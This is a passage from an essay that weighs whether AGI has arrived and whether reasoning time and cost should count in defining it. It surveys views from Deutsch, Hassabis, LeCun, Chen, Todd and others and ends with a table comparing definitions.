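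More than 20% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and can't, for example, total a bank deposit slip. Patel also asks Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, except in cases of brain damage, they could learn the subject, though they might need to absorb a whole intellectual culture first. Even if he is right, a test of AGI measures present abilities rather than this potential, so someone who can't total a deposit slip today would fail a test that includes that task.

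Buying more reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so it is more like speeding up the dog than rewiring it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can write notes and programs that change what it does later in the run. Researchers could see which description fits better by raising the budget and checking whether the model keeps solving new problems, as a slow person would, or stops improving well below the human level, as a fast dog would.

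More reasoning time may help a model on some tasks and not on others. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes were clearly not fast dogs in mathematics, but an agent that reasons for a week about a picture it has misread may be no better off than the dog. Vinge's question therefore has to be answered separately for each kind of task.

### Universal, but not yet general

Demis Hassabis accepts something close to Deutsch's view but denies that AGI has arrived. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, he replied on X to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who had dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Hassabis wrote that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". Fortune (2026) reports that a month later, at Davos, he said today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level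 AGI.

These statements are consistent. Hassabis was describing what an architecture could learn, which may take new data and further training. A customer who pays for a long run gets only more computation with the existing weights.

LeCun has since co-written a longer reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival. We think of Magnus Carlsen as brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. Even if the brain is roughly universal, the paper argues, its finite time, memory and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

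This objection is mainly to the word "general", which is ordinarily used more loosely, as in "general practitioner" for a doctor who doesn't treat every illness. It doesn't refute the argument about bought reasoning, which requires a model to match people, however specialised people are. But the point about finite time does count against the argument. If we judge people by what they can do in a realistic time, it is inconsistent to ignore time when we judge a machine.

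Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can learn to do things people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. A model that could eventually do everything, but needed months to adapt to each new job, would score poorly.

### The case that AGI is already here

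Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and describe three levels of evidence for it. The Turing-test level includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They concluded in February 2026 that language models had already reached the expert level. Their argument doesn't depend on the claim that a model can do everything if it runs for long enough.

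Chen and colleagues don't require AGI to reach the superhuman level, because hardly any person reaches it. The proofs of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis therefore add little to their case, although the proofs may have changed more people's minds than the article did. If their argument is right, AGI arrived before the runs that produced those proofs, and it didn't depend on anyone spending millions of dollars.

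Their critics think they reached that conclusion by changing the standard partway through. Daniel Story, another philosopher who replied on Daily Nous, points out that they begin with what humans can do and later reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They argue that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Story replies that a disembodied alien could be intelligent without being able to do almost everything that humans do, and so without meeting their original definition. They could avoid the problem by explicitly leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as Morris and colleagues do.

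Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when circumstances change. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it always gave accurate answers, even though it spoke only when asked. This reply works for a system that answers questions but is less convincing for work such as running a business, where deciding what to do next is a large part of the job. Buying a longer run wouldn't help with those decisions unless the model used the extra time to set sensible goals.

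*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence, arguing that such intelligence is a mix of different abilities and so the answer can be both yes and no. That fairly describes a machine with uneven abilities, but a company or government that has to act on the answer will still need to know which abilities are missing.

### The case that it isn't

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a model copes when conditions change, and that models still rely on people to set up their tasks and correct their work. They also play down AI's solutions to Erdős problems, some of which may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation can't apply to a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Their point about changing conditions is stronger, because even a famous proof solves one fixed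 problem.

Todd makes the most direct case against this argument in *Do we already have AGI?*, listing things at which AI was still worse than almost everyone. It struggled to manage anything that lasted more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A child could beat it at Pokémon, and it often failed at simple web navigation and fell for scams when running a vending machine. It also couldn't learn from experience beyond what fitted into its context.

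Benjamin Todd was writing about models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and parts of the list are now out of date. Newer models can finish software tasks that take people about a week, but a long programming job is a different kind of problem from dealing with a bathroom contractor who stops answering the phone. Even Astra scored only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on what would count as the real arrival of AGI.

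Todd also answers the claim that models already have the raw intelligence and only need better software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. Where software could fill a gap, he says that building it is a large part of the challenge, and that we don't have AGI until someone has built it. The same reply applies to the claim that a model would succeed with a budget nobody has tried.

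One of Todd's readers doubts that any comparison with people can work, because human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the time and tools allowed. But a comparison could set limits on both, as athletics officials do for tailwinds.

Much of the disagreement about whether time and money belong in the definition of AGI comes from a difference in purpose. Todd draws the line at the human level because, he argues, a system with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything people do would be like an expansion of the workforce and might cause explosive economic growth. A model that cost $2 million for a month of office work would have neither effect, so price matters to his definition. Chen and colleagues want to know what kinds of mind exist, and the price hardly matters for that.

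### A vague boundary

Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they say we can still recognise clear cases, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that a vague boundary matters more as models get closer to it. When GPT-4 was the best model available, it fell short whether AGI meant 80% of human tasks or all of them, and whether the budget for each task was $10 or $10,000. Now the choice of budget could decide whether a model counts as AGI.

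The arrival of AGI may not be obvious in hindsight either. According to Siegler, Greg Brockman suggested that future observers might look back at Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point. If Karpathy is right, we won't find the boundary by waiting, and people who want one will have to choose it.

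### What each definition implies

A system might meet every requirement of a definition but need long and costly runs for many of the tasks. Under most of the main definitions, that system either qualifies as generally intelligent or can't be classified because the definition isn't specific enough. Legg and Hutter's equation and Chollet's formula give scores with no pass mark, so a system can qualify under them only in the sense that long runs don't lower its score.

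| Definition | Would the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Yes | It concerns what a system can do and sets no limit on cost |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Speed and efficiency are not defining qualities |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Yes | Computation between actions is free |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Yes | Only the human experts have a time limit |
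| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, if it does simple tasks quickly | The speed tests cover only simple tasks, and price is a separate matter |
| Chollet's 2019 formula | Yes, if it needs little experience | It counts information, not computation |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Yes, if it meets the job's deadlines | There is no limit on spending |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not specified | The testers have a deadline, but the system has no stated time limit |
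| Burnell and colleagues | Not specified | They recommend measuring speed but don't require any particular speed |
| ARC Prize | Not specified | "As efficiently as a human" could refer to experience, time or money |
| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | "Outperform" may or may not include value for money |
| Majumdar's relative AGI | Not specified until someone sets the budget | The same system can qualify with one budget and fail with another |
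| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | No, if any task costs more than a worker would | Machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people |
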